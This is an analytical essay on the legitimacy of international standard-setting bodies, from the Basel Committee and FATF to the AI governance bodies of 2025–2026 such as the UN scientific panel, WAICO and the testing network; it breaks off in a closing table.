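Penalties make a standard more effective, but they often fall on people whose governments did not help write it. After the FATF lists a country such as Kenya or Nepal, importers and families there may pay more for bank transfers because of rules their governments had no vote on. Whether the FATF has the right to set such rules is a normative question about legitimacy, but surveys can show whether people believe it does.

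A body can draw legitimacy from five main sources:

- Consent of states. Governments have accepted the body and its powers, as the parties to the Chicago Convention did.
- Voice. The people and countries that a rule affects can influence it before adoption.
- Fair procedure. The body treats similar cases alike. The FATF is open to criticism here, because the United States never appeared on its lists despite poor ratings on company ownership.
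- Expertise. The people who write the rules know the subject.
- Good results. The body solves the problem for which governments created it.

In his work on the EU, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf introduced the distinction between input legitimacy, which comes from participation, and output legitimacy, which comes from results (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, 2019). Consent and voice are sources of input legitimacy. Fair procedure and expertise don't fit neatly into either category, so some scholars add a third, "throughput" legitimacy, for the quality of the process between participation and results.

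Different audiences also give these sources of legitimacy different weight. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that the requirements of legitimacy depend partly on which communities must accept a body's authority. Bank supervisors may accept a capital standard because it is technically sound, while a parliament wants to know who agreed to it.

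### A standard between consent and democracy

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define legitimacy as the right to rule, which includes the right to attach costs to breaking a rule. Their definition therefore covers a body like the FATF, even though its standards are not binding. They reject three simple tests:

- Consent of all states. Many governments are undemocratic and cannot pass on a legitimacy they do not have. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto.
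- Consent of democratic states. This is better, but a weak democracy often cannot afford to stay outside a body such as the WTO, so its consent is hardly voluntary. Democracies also tend to neglect the interests of foreigners.
- Democracy on a world scale. There is no global electorate, and no shared public debate or press through which one could control these bodies.

They also warn against requiring a body to be fully just, because people disagree about what justice requires and progress towards it depends on working institutions. They propose a less demanding standard with three parts. First, democratic states should continue to consent to the body. Second, the body should meet three substantive criteria: it must not persist in serious injustice, it must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and its conduct must broadly match its own procedures and goals.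 Third, it must give outsiders the information they need to check whether it meets these conditions and to challenge its goals.

Buchanan and Keohane emphasize information so heavily because outsiders can rarely observe a body's performance directly, but they can notice when it refuses to answer questions. If a seller won't let a buyer take a used car to a mechanic, the buyer will assume something is wrong with the car. Outsiders can draw the same conclusion about a secretive body.

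Accountability, on this view, has three elements: a standard of conduct, information about whether officials meet it, and someone who can penalize them if they do not. Most international bodies have all three, but they often answer to the wrong people. The World Bank, for example, has long been highly accountable to its largest donors, but this does little to protect the people its projects affect.

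### The charge against clubs

Clubs that write standards for the whole world are the hardest case. Barr and Miller (2006), in *Global Administrative Law*, set out the charge against the Basel Committee before they defend it. It has three main parts:

- Non-members bear the rules. More than 100 countries outside the committee adopted the 1988 accord, partly because their banks needed to meet it to operate in the main financial centres. The article's authors also found over 30 letters in which governments seeking IMF loans promised to comply better with the committee's principles for supervisors.
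- Parliaments see the rules late. In 2003 the European Parliament complained that the Basel accord had come about without "any form of democratic mandate or control" on its part.
- Industry has the best access. Large banks can afford specialists to follow the talks, and Basel II let them use their own risk models. Critics took this as a sign that the banks had captured the committee.

In *The Basel Committee and Global Governance*, a paper for a meeting of developing countries' finance officials, Alexander (2003) adds that this lack of accountability makes the standards worse. A committee that hears mainly from rich countries is likely to overlook how a rule would work in a different kind of economy.

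Rich countries can also object to clubs they don't belong to. Norway is among the richest countries in the world but has no seat of its own in the G20, which its former foreign minister Jonas Gahr Støre called "a self-appointed group" (Dellmuth and Tallberg 2023, *Communication about Procedure and Performance*).

### Open consultation and domestic rules

The defence rests first on how much the Basel process changed between the first two accords. According to Barr and Miller, the committee negotiated Basel I behind closed doors and presented it as settled. Alexander reports a six-month comment period on the draft, so the process was not completely closed, but Basel II was much more open. The committee published three full drafts:

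| Draft of Basel II | Comments received |
|---|---|
| June 1999 | More than 200 |
| January 2001 | 259 |
| 2003 | 187 |

It also put comments on its website and ran studies of the likely effect on capital with more than 350 banks from over 40 countries. The committee made important changes to the text, such as lowering the capital charge for loans to small businesses and giving supervisors more discretion over operational risk, which covers losses from fraud or failed systems.

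It is unclear how much of this was due to the comments. Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, had publicly opposed the treatment of small businesses, and an objection from a member's head of government probably had more influence than any letter. Barr and Miller acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of outside comments from that of bargaining among regulators.

They also argue that a Basel standard still has to pass through national procedures. In 2003 American regulators asked the public how to apply the draft and what position the regulators should take in the negotiations. They received 125 comments, including more than 25 from community organisations, whereas only one community group had commented to the Basel Committee on its 2001 draft. People seem more likely to take part in their own country, where they know the procedure and can see what is at stake.

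This largely answers the complaint about parliaments. European legislators proposed 887 amendments to the law that put Basel II into effect, and American politicians helped delay the accord until the financial crisis had begun. It answers the complaint about industry access less well, because banks and their associations sent most of the comments at the international level. Even an open consultation gives unequal access when only one side can afford to analyse a 541-page draft.

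The defence is least convincing for countries outside the committee. The committee consulted their supervisors through a liaison group, which helped to produce a simpler version of the capital rules. But a national procedure offers little protection to a country that needs an IMF loan or access to foreign markets. Barr and Miller accept that developing countries could rightly ask for seats on the committee. The enlargement of 2009 gave seats to the largest of them and left the rest to follow rules set by others.

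Letting countries vary a standard can also lead them to compete by weakening it. The article treats such variation as a source of legitimacy, as long as countries respect the essential principles. Twenty years later, its co-author Michael Barr, by then a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that American deviations from Basel III could start a race to the bottom.

### The Basel Committee against the criteria

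Applied to the Basel Committee, the standard of Buchanan and Keohane gives a mixed result:

| Criterion | In the committee's favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of democratic states | Members decide by consensus and choose whether to adopt each text | Many democracies that use the standards have no seat |
| No serious injustice | No record of violating basic human rights | Little, since the criterion sets a low bar |
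| Benefit compared with alternatives | The 1988 accord raised banks' capital, and supervisors acting alone would have struggled to do the same | Basel II relied heavily on banks' own estimates of risk |
| Conduct that matches its goals | It publishes poor grades even for powerful members | Members can ignore a poor grade for years |
| Information and openness to challenge | It publishes drafts, comments and impact studies | It deliberates in private, and few outsiders can follow the technical detail |

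The committee does best on benefits and worst on consent. Its openness to challenge has improved since 1988, but a government without a seat still has no way to hold it to account. Two people who agree on every entry in the table could still disagree about whether the committee is legitimate, because they may weigh the criteria differently. Buchanan and Keohane say only that a body's claim to legitimacy becomes stronger as it satisfies more of them.

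### How charities changed an FATF recommendation

Rules can also harm people within member countries whom the negotiators did not think to consult. When the FATF took on terrorist financing in October 2001, it adopted a recommendation that countries ensure nobody could misuse non-profit organisations for this purpose. It described these organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to such abuse.

The recommendation harmed charities in two ways. It gave governments a respectable reason to control organisations they disliked. Egypt and Tunisia, both authoritarian at the time, were among the few countries that assessors rated fully compliant with it. Banks also began to treat charities as risky customers. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American coalition, about two-thirds of American charities that worked abroad reported problems such as delayed transfers or closed accounts.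 About four in ten had carried cash instead. Cash is harder to trace, so the rule partly undermined its own purpose. Buchanan and Keohane count this as a reason to doubt a body's legitimacy.

Charities in several countries formed a coalition, collected evidence from the FATF's country evaluations and took it to the secretariat and member governments. In June 2016 the FATF removed from its recommendation the claim that the whole sector was particularly vulnerable. Countries now had to identify which organisations were at risk and apply proportionate measures to them. The FATF began studying the unintended consequences of its standards in 2021. In November 2023 it revised the recommendation again to discourage measures that disrupt legitimate charitable work.

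The case suggests that outsiders without a vote can correct a standard if they can obtain the relevant information. The campaign was probably not the only cause, because the FATF had been moving towards risk-based rules in general since 2012. The campaign also took 15 years to win the first major revision, and the better text did not end the abuse. In December 2020, more than four years after the FATF began requiring proportionate measures, Turkey cited the FATF's evaluation in support of a law that let its interior ministry suspend charity officials facing terrorism charges.

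### What makes people trust an international body

Scholars long argued whether people judge international bodies by their procedures or by their results. Dellmuth and colleagues tested this in late 2016 with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. They randomly assigned each person to a control group or to a group that read a short positive statement about a body. Everyone then rated their confidence in that body from 0 to 10. The questions covered the UN's work on military conflicts and climate change, and the IMF.

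All six statements raised confidence:

| Statement about the body | What it represents | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its actions strengthen democracy in the countries affected | Democratic results | 0.53 |
| It responds on time | Efficient procedure | 0.46 |
| It holds its meetings in public | Democratic procedure | 0.43 |
| Its actions benefit everyone equally | Fair results | 0.38 |
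| Its actions are effective | Effective results | 0.37 |
| All countries have an equal say | Fair procedure | 0.26 |

Procedures and results both matter, and neither is clearly more important. The largest effect is only about 5 per cent of the scale, but that is roughly the difference between the control group's confidence in the UN Security Council and its confidence in the IMF. Dellmuth and colleagues expect larger effects in real life, where people hear such claims repeatedly and bad news makes a stronger impression than good news. But people answered immediately after reading the statement, and the effect may fade.

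The averages also hide large differences between bodies. Five of the six statements had a clear effect on confidence in the IMF. Only the two on democracy had a clear effect for the UN's work on conflicts, and none did for its work on climate change. Dellmuth and Tallberg added four regional organisations from the same survey and again found an overall effect for every statement, of between 0.24 and 0.42. They found no clear effect for any of the regional organisations individually, but respondents in only one country answered questions about each, so a small effect would have been hard to detect.

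The weak effect of an equal say is surprising, since rule-takers often complain that they have no say. One possible reason is that some respondents didn't believe the statement that countries have an equal say, because they knew that the IMF weights votes and that five members of the Security Council have a veto. Earlier research by Tana Johnson, which Dellmuth and colleagues cite, found that bodies are seen as less legitimate when they give major states a special say.

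There is some similar evidence on AI. *The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance* (Lünich and Starke, 2026) reviews surveys from different countries and finds that people's judgements of how AI is governed depend on perceived transparency, fairness, accountability and results, with differences between cultures.

These studies measure public opinion, but few people have heard of the Basel Committee, and its standards depend more on supervisors, banks and legislators. Greater public confidence may make it easier for a government to follow an international rule, but the experiments did not test whether governments follow such rules.

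### Does a wider voice weaken standards?

There is a good case that negotiating in small, private groups helps countries reach effective agreements. Britain and the United States agreed on common capital rules in 1987, and the Basel Committee had turned them into an accord by July 1988, whereas Basel II took five years from the first draft. Buchanan and Keohane concede that public bargaining can also encourage negotiators to take extreme positions for an audience at home. Hoffman's team reviewed treaties and found that their effects seemed to shrink as more countries took part.

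Barr and Miller find it ironic that Basel's closed process of the 1980s produced an accord that spread around the world, while the more open one produced rules too complicated for most developing countries. The rules were complicated largely because they tried to match capital more closely to risk, and less because the process was open. Large banks also wanted that closer match, so the problem may have been that some participants had much more influence than others.

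China and India provide evidence for the opposite view. Before they joined the committee in 2009, both declined to apply Basel II's capital rules to their banks. The committee later rated their Basel III rules compliant, China's in 2013 and India's in 2015. Both ratings were higher than those of the United States and the EU. A seat may have made them more willing to adopt the standard, but their supervisors had also gained experience, and as members they faced assessments that outsiders did not.

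Giving many participants a voice weakens standards much less when no single participant can block the result. ICAO, for example, consults all its members on draft standards but leaves adoption to its Council. This consultation takes a few months and can reveal mistakes. Wide participation also weakens standards more when a procedural vote can delay the result for a year, as in the talks on shipping emissions.

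### When dissatisfied states build rivals

Most excluded states have not openly ignored the rules, although those who favour giving more states a voice warn that they will. Barr and Miller cite a survey in which 88 of 107 countries outside the Basel Committee intended to adopt Basel II. Many later adopted only parts of it. Exclusion may therefore have led to selective compliance more than to refusal, but a lack of trained supervisors would have had the same effect.

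Powerful states can also move an issue to a friendlier body or create a new one. *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), by Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, describes how coalitions may do this when they are unhappy with an institution and cannot change it from within. Germany, for example, thought the International Energy Agency paid too little attention to renewable energy, so it led the creation of a separate agency for renewables in 2009.

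Germany was already a member of the older agency, so exclusion cannot have been the reason. China was not excluded from the IMF or the World Bank either, but it had far fewer votes than its economy justified, and the US Congress was holding up the reform that would have given it more. In 2013 China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members, including Britain and Germany, although the United States had urged its allies to stay out.

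China also wanted more influence in Asia and contracts for its construction companies, so faster IMF reform might not have prevented the new bank. The bank did not weaken standards as much as its critics had feared. It adopted environmental and social rules similar to the World Bank's, and the two banks have financed many projects together.

Most states that follow a body's standards without a say in them never build a rival body, because they lack the money and allies. The Basel Committee and the FATF have excluded most of the world for decades without facing a serious competitor. A body therefore takes the greatest risk when it gives too little say to a state that could attract others to an alternative, as China may do with WAICO. Case studies cannot show how often giving a state more say would have prevented a rival, because nobody can observe what that state would have done.

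### Equal states and equal people

Giving every state one vote would address many complaints about clubs of states, but it would not represent people equally. Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants and India more than 1.4 billion, yet each has one vote in the UN General Assembly. The 97 least populous members make up a majority of the Assembly but have less than 5% of the world's population.

Measured by population, a body with few members can be more representative than its size suggests. The countries on the Basel Committee had about an eighth of the world's people before 2009 and have well over half today. If every country voted in proportion to its population, China and India would together hold more than a third of the votes. Neither selective membership nor population-weighted voting guarantees that a government will represent its own people, and a small country with no seat may still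 bear the full burden of a rule.

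## The AI bodies that governments have created

In AI, a few countries have most of the technology, but many more will feel its effects. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and more than 150 countries have no such centres, according to UN figures in Camelli and de Mooij (2026), *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments have responded by creating many separate bodies. The main ones compare as follows in late 2026, unless the table gives another date:

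| Body | Members | Mandate | How it decides | Staff and money | Output so far | Main absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts, as individuals | Study | The experts agree on their own reports | UN staff | Preliminary report, July 2026 | No state has a seat, and the United States opposed the appointments |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members, with companies, scientists and campaigners taking part | Convene | It does not negotiate texts | Existing UN staff and voluntary contributions | One session, July 2026 | None formally |
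| OECD and Global Partnership on AI | 44 countries (2024) | Study and recommend | Consensus | OECD secretariat, members' contributions | Recommendation of 2019, shared definition, databases of policies and incidents | China, Russia |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Institutes or offices of nine countries and the EU (2025) | Study, mainly by developing and comparing tests | Voluntary agreement | No separate staff, and each member pays for its own work | Three joint testing exercises (2025) | China |
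| Council of Europe convention on AI | Signatories include the EU, Britain and the United States, but nobody had ratified it (March 2026) | Set binding rules and review parties' reports | Each state ratifies for itself | Council of Europe secretariat | Treaty text, 2024 | China, Russia |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding members | Convene and help members build AI capacity | No published voting rules | Seat in Shanghai, no published funding rules | Founding agreement, July 2026 | United States and the rest of the G7 |
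| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Convene and exchange information on incidents | Both must agree | Officials of both governments | Announcement, September 2026 | Every other country |

None of these bodies can inspect an AI company or order it to change a model. China is not part of the OECD partnership, the testing network or the convention. The United States is not part of WAICO and voted against the UN panel's membership. Only the UN's Global Dialogue and the bilateral talks include both governments.

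*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that having so many overlapping bodies has advantages. They can experiment, adapt faster than a central authority and carry on if one of them collapses, much as the internet reroutes data when a connection fails. The paper also predicts that like-minded allies will cooperate most deeply, because larger groups have less in common. But adding a third or fourth body without China does not give anyone more influence over Chinese developers.

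### How the UN chose its 40 experts

An advisory group that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023 proposed the UN's two AI bodies, an independent scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, in its final report. Governments endorsed both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), the Russian text of resolution 79/325, sets out the terms of both. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025.

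The panel's members got their seats in three steps:

1. The UN published an open call, and more than 2,600 people applied.
2. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, balancing expertise, region and gender. No more than two could have the same nationality or the same employer.
3. The General Assembly appointed the 40 for three years. They serve as individuals and do not represent their governments.

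Governments had agreed on the procedure, but the United States and Paraguay voted against the resulting list of 40 experts, two of whom are American. The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining and more than 70 countries not voting. The American delegate argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, but the United States has no veto in the Assembly and could not prevent the appointments.

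The panel's task is to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military. It must publish a summary report every year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. Unlike the IPCC, whose summaries need governments' approval, the AI panel decides on its own text. Its experts can therefore work faster and more freely, but governments can more easily dismiss a text they had no part in approving.

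Access to information may be a bigger difference. Climate scientists can measure temperatures and emissions without asking oil companies for data. But much of the evidence about the most capable AI models belongs to the companies that build them, and the UN panel has no power to demand it.

The panel released its Preliminary Report in Geneva in July 2026. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), the report presents evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions, and stresses the need for guardrails. Hickok and her co-authors belong to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that proposed such a panel in 2023, so their summary may emphasise the findings closest to their work.

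### The UN's Global Dialogue

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July. The General Assembly designed this annual two-day meeting for discussion, and the meeting does not draft treaties. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session. Companies, researchers and campaigners took part alongside governments. The next session is due in May 2027.

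This format suits countries that have had little say elsewhere. Camelli and de Mooij count 118 countries that existing international AI initiatives leave out. Governments also have little reason to stay away or obstruct the meeting, because nobody has to accept a text at the end. But they leave without having committed to anything.

Before the first session, Camelli and de Mooij warned against "two days of scripted national statements" and wanted governments to use the first two sessions to prepare a Global AI Governance Roadmap with six annexes. One annex would set up a common framework for testing frontier AI, and another would help countries obtain computing power, data and skills. Their plan would start a negotiation at a meeting designed to avoid one, which would require consent that governments have not yet given. The resolution does offer an opening, because it asks the co-chairs of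 the second session to seek "common understandings" on priorities ahead of the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact.

Guterres announced four initiatives of his own at the first session: a pledge on child safety, a network for building AI skills and capacity, a Global Fund for AI and a scheme for disclosing AI's environmental effects. He leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to find the money and the partners. That may be difficult, since the UN gave the Dialogue no new funds from its regular budget.

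### The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD has a much longer record than the UN's new bodies. Its 2019 recommendation contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five pieces of advice for governments, and its definition of an AI system appears in national and European law. It also runs databases of AI policies and reported incidents, and publishes reports that some companies write about their own practices under a voluntary G7 code.

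The Global Partnership on AI began as a separate body. Canada and France led its creation in 2020, with 15 founding members, including the United States, India and the EU. Working groups of experts studied subjects such as data governance and the future of work, with support from centres in Montreal and Paris. The partnership worked on many of the same subjects as the OECD, which also hosted its secretariat, and in July 2024 the two merged their AI work. All 44 countries in the combined partnership take part as equals, including those outside the OECD, such as India, Brazil, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

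The merger gave these countries a formal role in the OECD's work on AI without the long accession procedure, but they still had to accept the OECD's values. The partnership's founders had committed to AI that respects human rights and their "shared democratic values", so China seems unlikely to become a member.

### The testing network

The governments in the testing network wanted specialists who could examine advanced models themselves. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. A year later, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

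Their resources differ widely. In 2023 Britain gave its institute's predecessor £100 million, while Congress gave the American institute $10 million for 2024. The network has no budget that could even this out, so it depends heavily on the few members with large technical teams.

By the summer of 2025, members had completed three joint exercises:

| Exercise | What the members tested |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Britain, Singapore and the United States tested one of Meta's Llama models on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages |
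| Early 2025 | A larger group tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi and Kiswahili |
| Mid-2025 | Members tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, for leaks of sensitive data, fraud and cybersecurity risks |

In such an exercise, the institutes agree on a set of tasks, run them separately and compare their scores. If two institutes get different results for the same model, the cause may be a translation, a technical setting or the way they grade answers. In the second exercise, safeguards varied between languages and types of harm, and the grades given by an AI model did not always match those of human reviewers.

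These are coordination problems, since every institute gains from tests that others can repeat. The network cannot require companies to submit a model for testing or to delay the release of one that fails. In the first two exercises, the members used models that anyone can download, so they did not need a company's permission. Testing a closed model before release usually requires an agreement with its developer, which each institute negotiates for itself.

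In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain had already changed "safety" to "security" in its institute's name, and the Trump administration had turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Removing "safety" from the network's name made it easier for the United States to stay, and suggests how much a network of government agencies depends on the priorities of its most important member.

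### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe chose to create a treaty on AI. Its 46 member states negotiated the text with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Japan, Israel, Mexico and Australia, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). Parties must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, provide remedies for people whose rights are violated and report regularly to a conference of the parties.

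States on any continent can join the treaty, but it is not neutral about political systems. In the preamble, the parties say they wish to extend their cooperation to other states that share the same values (Council of Europe, *Convenția-cadru a Consiliului Europei privind inteligența artificială*, in Romanian).

The convention also has large exceptions. It does not apply to national security activities, and it mostly exempts research on systems not yet in use. Its duties apply fully to public authorities and companies that act for them. For other companies, each party decides whether to apply the same duties or address the risks another way. The United States had wanted to limit the treaty to the public sector, and this compromise kept the country in the talks.

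The United States, Britain, the EU and seven others signed the treaty on its opening day in September 2024, and more followed. It takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. This is a low threshold, but by March 2026 nobody had ratified, so the only one of these bodies designed to set binding rules for AI had not yet bound anyone. Some governments may be waiting until their domestic laws are ready. Ratification would be harder for the United States because it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

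### WAICO from proposal to ratification

China has taken part in UN work on AI, but it did not help write the OECD's principles or the Council of Europe's treaty. On 26 July 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. The government published a 13-point plan for governing AI the same day. In June 2026 China was still preparing to set up the organization and inviting other countries to join the effort, as Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) shows.

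The founding agreement was ready a month later. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed it for China at a ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and Guterres attended. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries among the signatories.

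Eight more countries signed in Beijing's next round two weeks later: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That makes 37, but the Chinese government refers to 38 founding members. The original 29 may not have included China itself, or another country may have signed with less publicity.

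On 6 November the Standing Committee of China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The organisation was not yet operating, and he promised to push ahead with setting it up and to focus on practical cooperation with developing countries.

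Russian Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin soon signed a decree accepting the agreement as well, as *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Kazakov, 2026) reported on 18 November. The decree instructs the Russian foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, so China apparently keeps the official record of which countries have joined.

The WAICO treaty received two approvals in just over four months, while the Council of Europe convention received none in eighteen, but the two treaties require very different things. A state that ratifies the convention may have to change its laws and create remedies for its citizens, whereas there is no sign that a WAICO member has to do either.

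### What WAICO asks of its members

The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, it will concentrate on three tasks:

- Capacity building. Members will exchange policies, train people and do joint research, so that developing countries get better access to AI.
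- Matching supply and demand. The organisation will bring together countries that need AI technology and those that can provide it, and will encourage open-source development.
- Support for the UN. Members will help to carry out the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals.

Safety is also among WAICO's aims. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists promoting safe and ethical AI as the third of WAICO's tasks, after widening cooperation and improving access. But none of the three involves testing models, setting limits or checking what companies do.

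Chinese officials have tried hard to reassure countries that might hesitate to join. Sun and Zhou report that members will remain free to cooperate with others, and that membership will not place unnecessary restrictions on their AI development. These terms make it easy for governments to agree to join, but they also mean that membership alone is no evidence that a government will treat AI differently.

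The agreement covers the organisation's structure, decision procedure and membership, but the Chinese announcements do not include its text. The ratification decision, which Beijing Daily prints in full in *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence without an annex. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public version of the agreement showing its most important rules, such as how members vote, who pays and how many ratifications it needs to enter into force.

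These rules will determine how much control China has. When China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, anyone could work out from the published treaty that China's share of about 26 per cent of the votes was enough to block decisions that needed 75 per cent. In WAICO, China could have one vote among 38 and still dominate if it provides most of the money, staff and technology. Publishing the agreement would be an obvious first step towards meeting Buchanan and Keohane's standard of openness to outsiders.

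### A study of 15 AI instruments

A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with 14 other AI instruments and institutions. They recorded how each one admits members and placed it on a scale of breadth from 0 for a club to 1 for a universal body. They also rated the emphasis that each founding text puts on different principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of these ratings in an index:

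orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A text that fully emphasises the first three principles and gives half weight to rights and safety would score 3 − 1 = 2. Two further scales measure the emphasis on closing the gap between rich and poor countries, from 0 to 2, and how much formal machinery exists, from 0 to 5. An institution earns a point for formal machinery for each of five things it has: a published founding document, permanent staff, money of its own, a procedure for decisions and a clear list of members. Ten of the 15 results show the pattern:

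| Instrument or institution | Entry | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Formal machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Open to all | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| Statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Open to all | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
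| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Open to all | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| OECD AI principles | Depends on capability | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Depends on values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Depends on values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | Depends on values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

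Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the only organisation to combine membership open to every state, no test of values and an agenda built around development. The only other instrument that combines all three is China's own 2023 initiative, which is a declaration and not an organisation. None of the eight Western or like-minded instruments in the full sample gets the top score for development, while six of the other seven do.

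How empty WAICO's corner of the map looks depends on the index. The index adds three principles and subtracts two, so it runs from −2 to +3, and a text that fully emphasised all five would score +1 instead of 0. UNESCO's recommendation scores +1, with the highest marks for breadth and development. If every universal body with a positive score counted, UNESCO would already be in that corner. Guey and colleagues keep it apart because its text is anchored in human rights. That distinction is reasonable, but it rests more on their reading of the text than on the scores.

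The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. The scores are judgements, and nobody has tested whether independent coders would reach the same ones. The sample is a small part of a field with more than 100 institutions. WAICO's scores come from Chinese statements of intent, while those for several other bodies come from negotiated legal texts, and founders tend to describe their plans favourably. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and their conclusion that WAICO meets a real need is also the Chinese government's argument for it. This does not make the coding wrong, and they have published their data so that others can check it.

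The study predates the signing, which allows a first test of its three predictions:

- WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries that Western-led bodies leave out. The known signatories fit this well.
- Membership would carry no political condition. China's open invitation points that way, but only the text of the agreement could confirm it.
- Few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI. At least two do, Brazil and Serbia, and Serbia hosted the partnership's summit in December 2024.

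The overlap is small, but it suggests that governments do not see the two camps as mutually exclusive. Brazil and Indonesia signed the WAICO agreement while applying to join the OECD. Georgia signed both the Council of Europe convention and the WAICO agreement. For a country without its own frontier developers, it makes sense to accept training and technology from one group and market access from another.

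Guey and colleagues consider whether WAICO will compete with Western clubs, complement the UN or coordinate the positions of developing countries. They find the last most likely and call it "a caucus with an address". If they are right, WAICO would have its main influence in other bodies, for example if its 38 members took a common position in a UN vote. Those members make up a fifth of the General Assembly, though nothing yet shows that they would vote together.

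### The United States and China

The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, also deal with each other directly. In 2024 each supported the other's resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly, and their officials held a first round of talks in Geneva that May. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In early 2025, Kerry and colleagues still described this cooperation as tentative and narrow, and argued that no wider agreement on military AI was possible unless these two governments agreed first.

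In September 2026, after a summit between the two countries, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month. Rivals have made similar arrangements before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent accidents between their navies. Neither step required them to trust each other or give up any weapons.

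An incident channel is easier to agree on than a limit on AI development, because both governments lose if one mistakes an accident for an attack. If an AI agent from one country broke into a computer network in the other, a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. A government may still be tempted to hide an embarrassing failure or a deliberate operation, and it may not know about an incident until a company reports it.

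The bilateral dialogue includes the two governments with the most direct authority over frontier developers, while neither the OECD nor WAICO includes both. The other 191 UN members have no say in the dialogue, even if an incident happens on their territory.

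## What influence a voluntary body could have over advanced AI

Basel capital rules, FATF recommendations and Codex food standards gained influence because regulators could apply them at home, assessors could see how a country's system worked in practice, markets reacted to a bad grade, or courts relied on the text. A voluntary body for frontier AI could draw on the same four sources. Each exists only in part in late 2026:

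| Source of influence | What exists | What is missing | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators who can apply what they negotiate | EU and Californian laws on frontier developers, and American requests to limit some releases | A forum for the regulators of all the leading AI states | The American and Chinese governments, with the EU |
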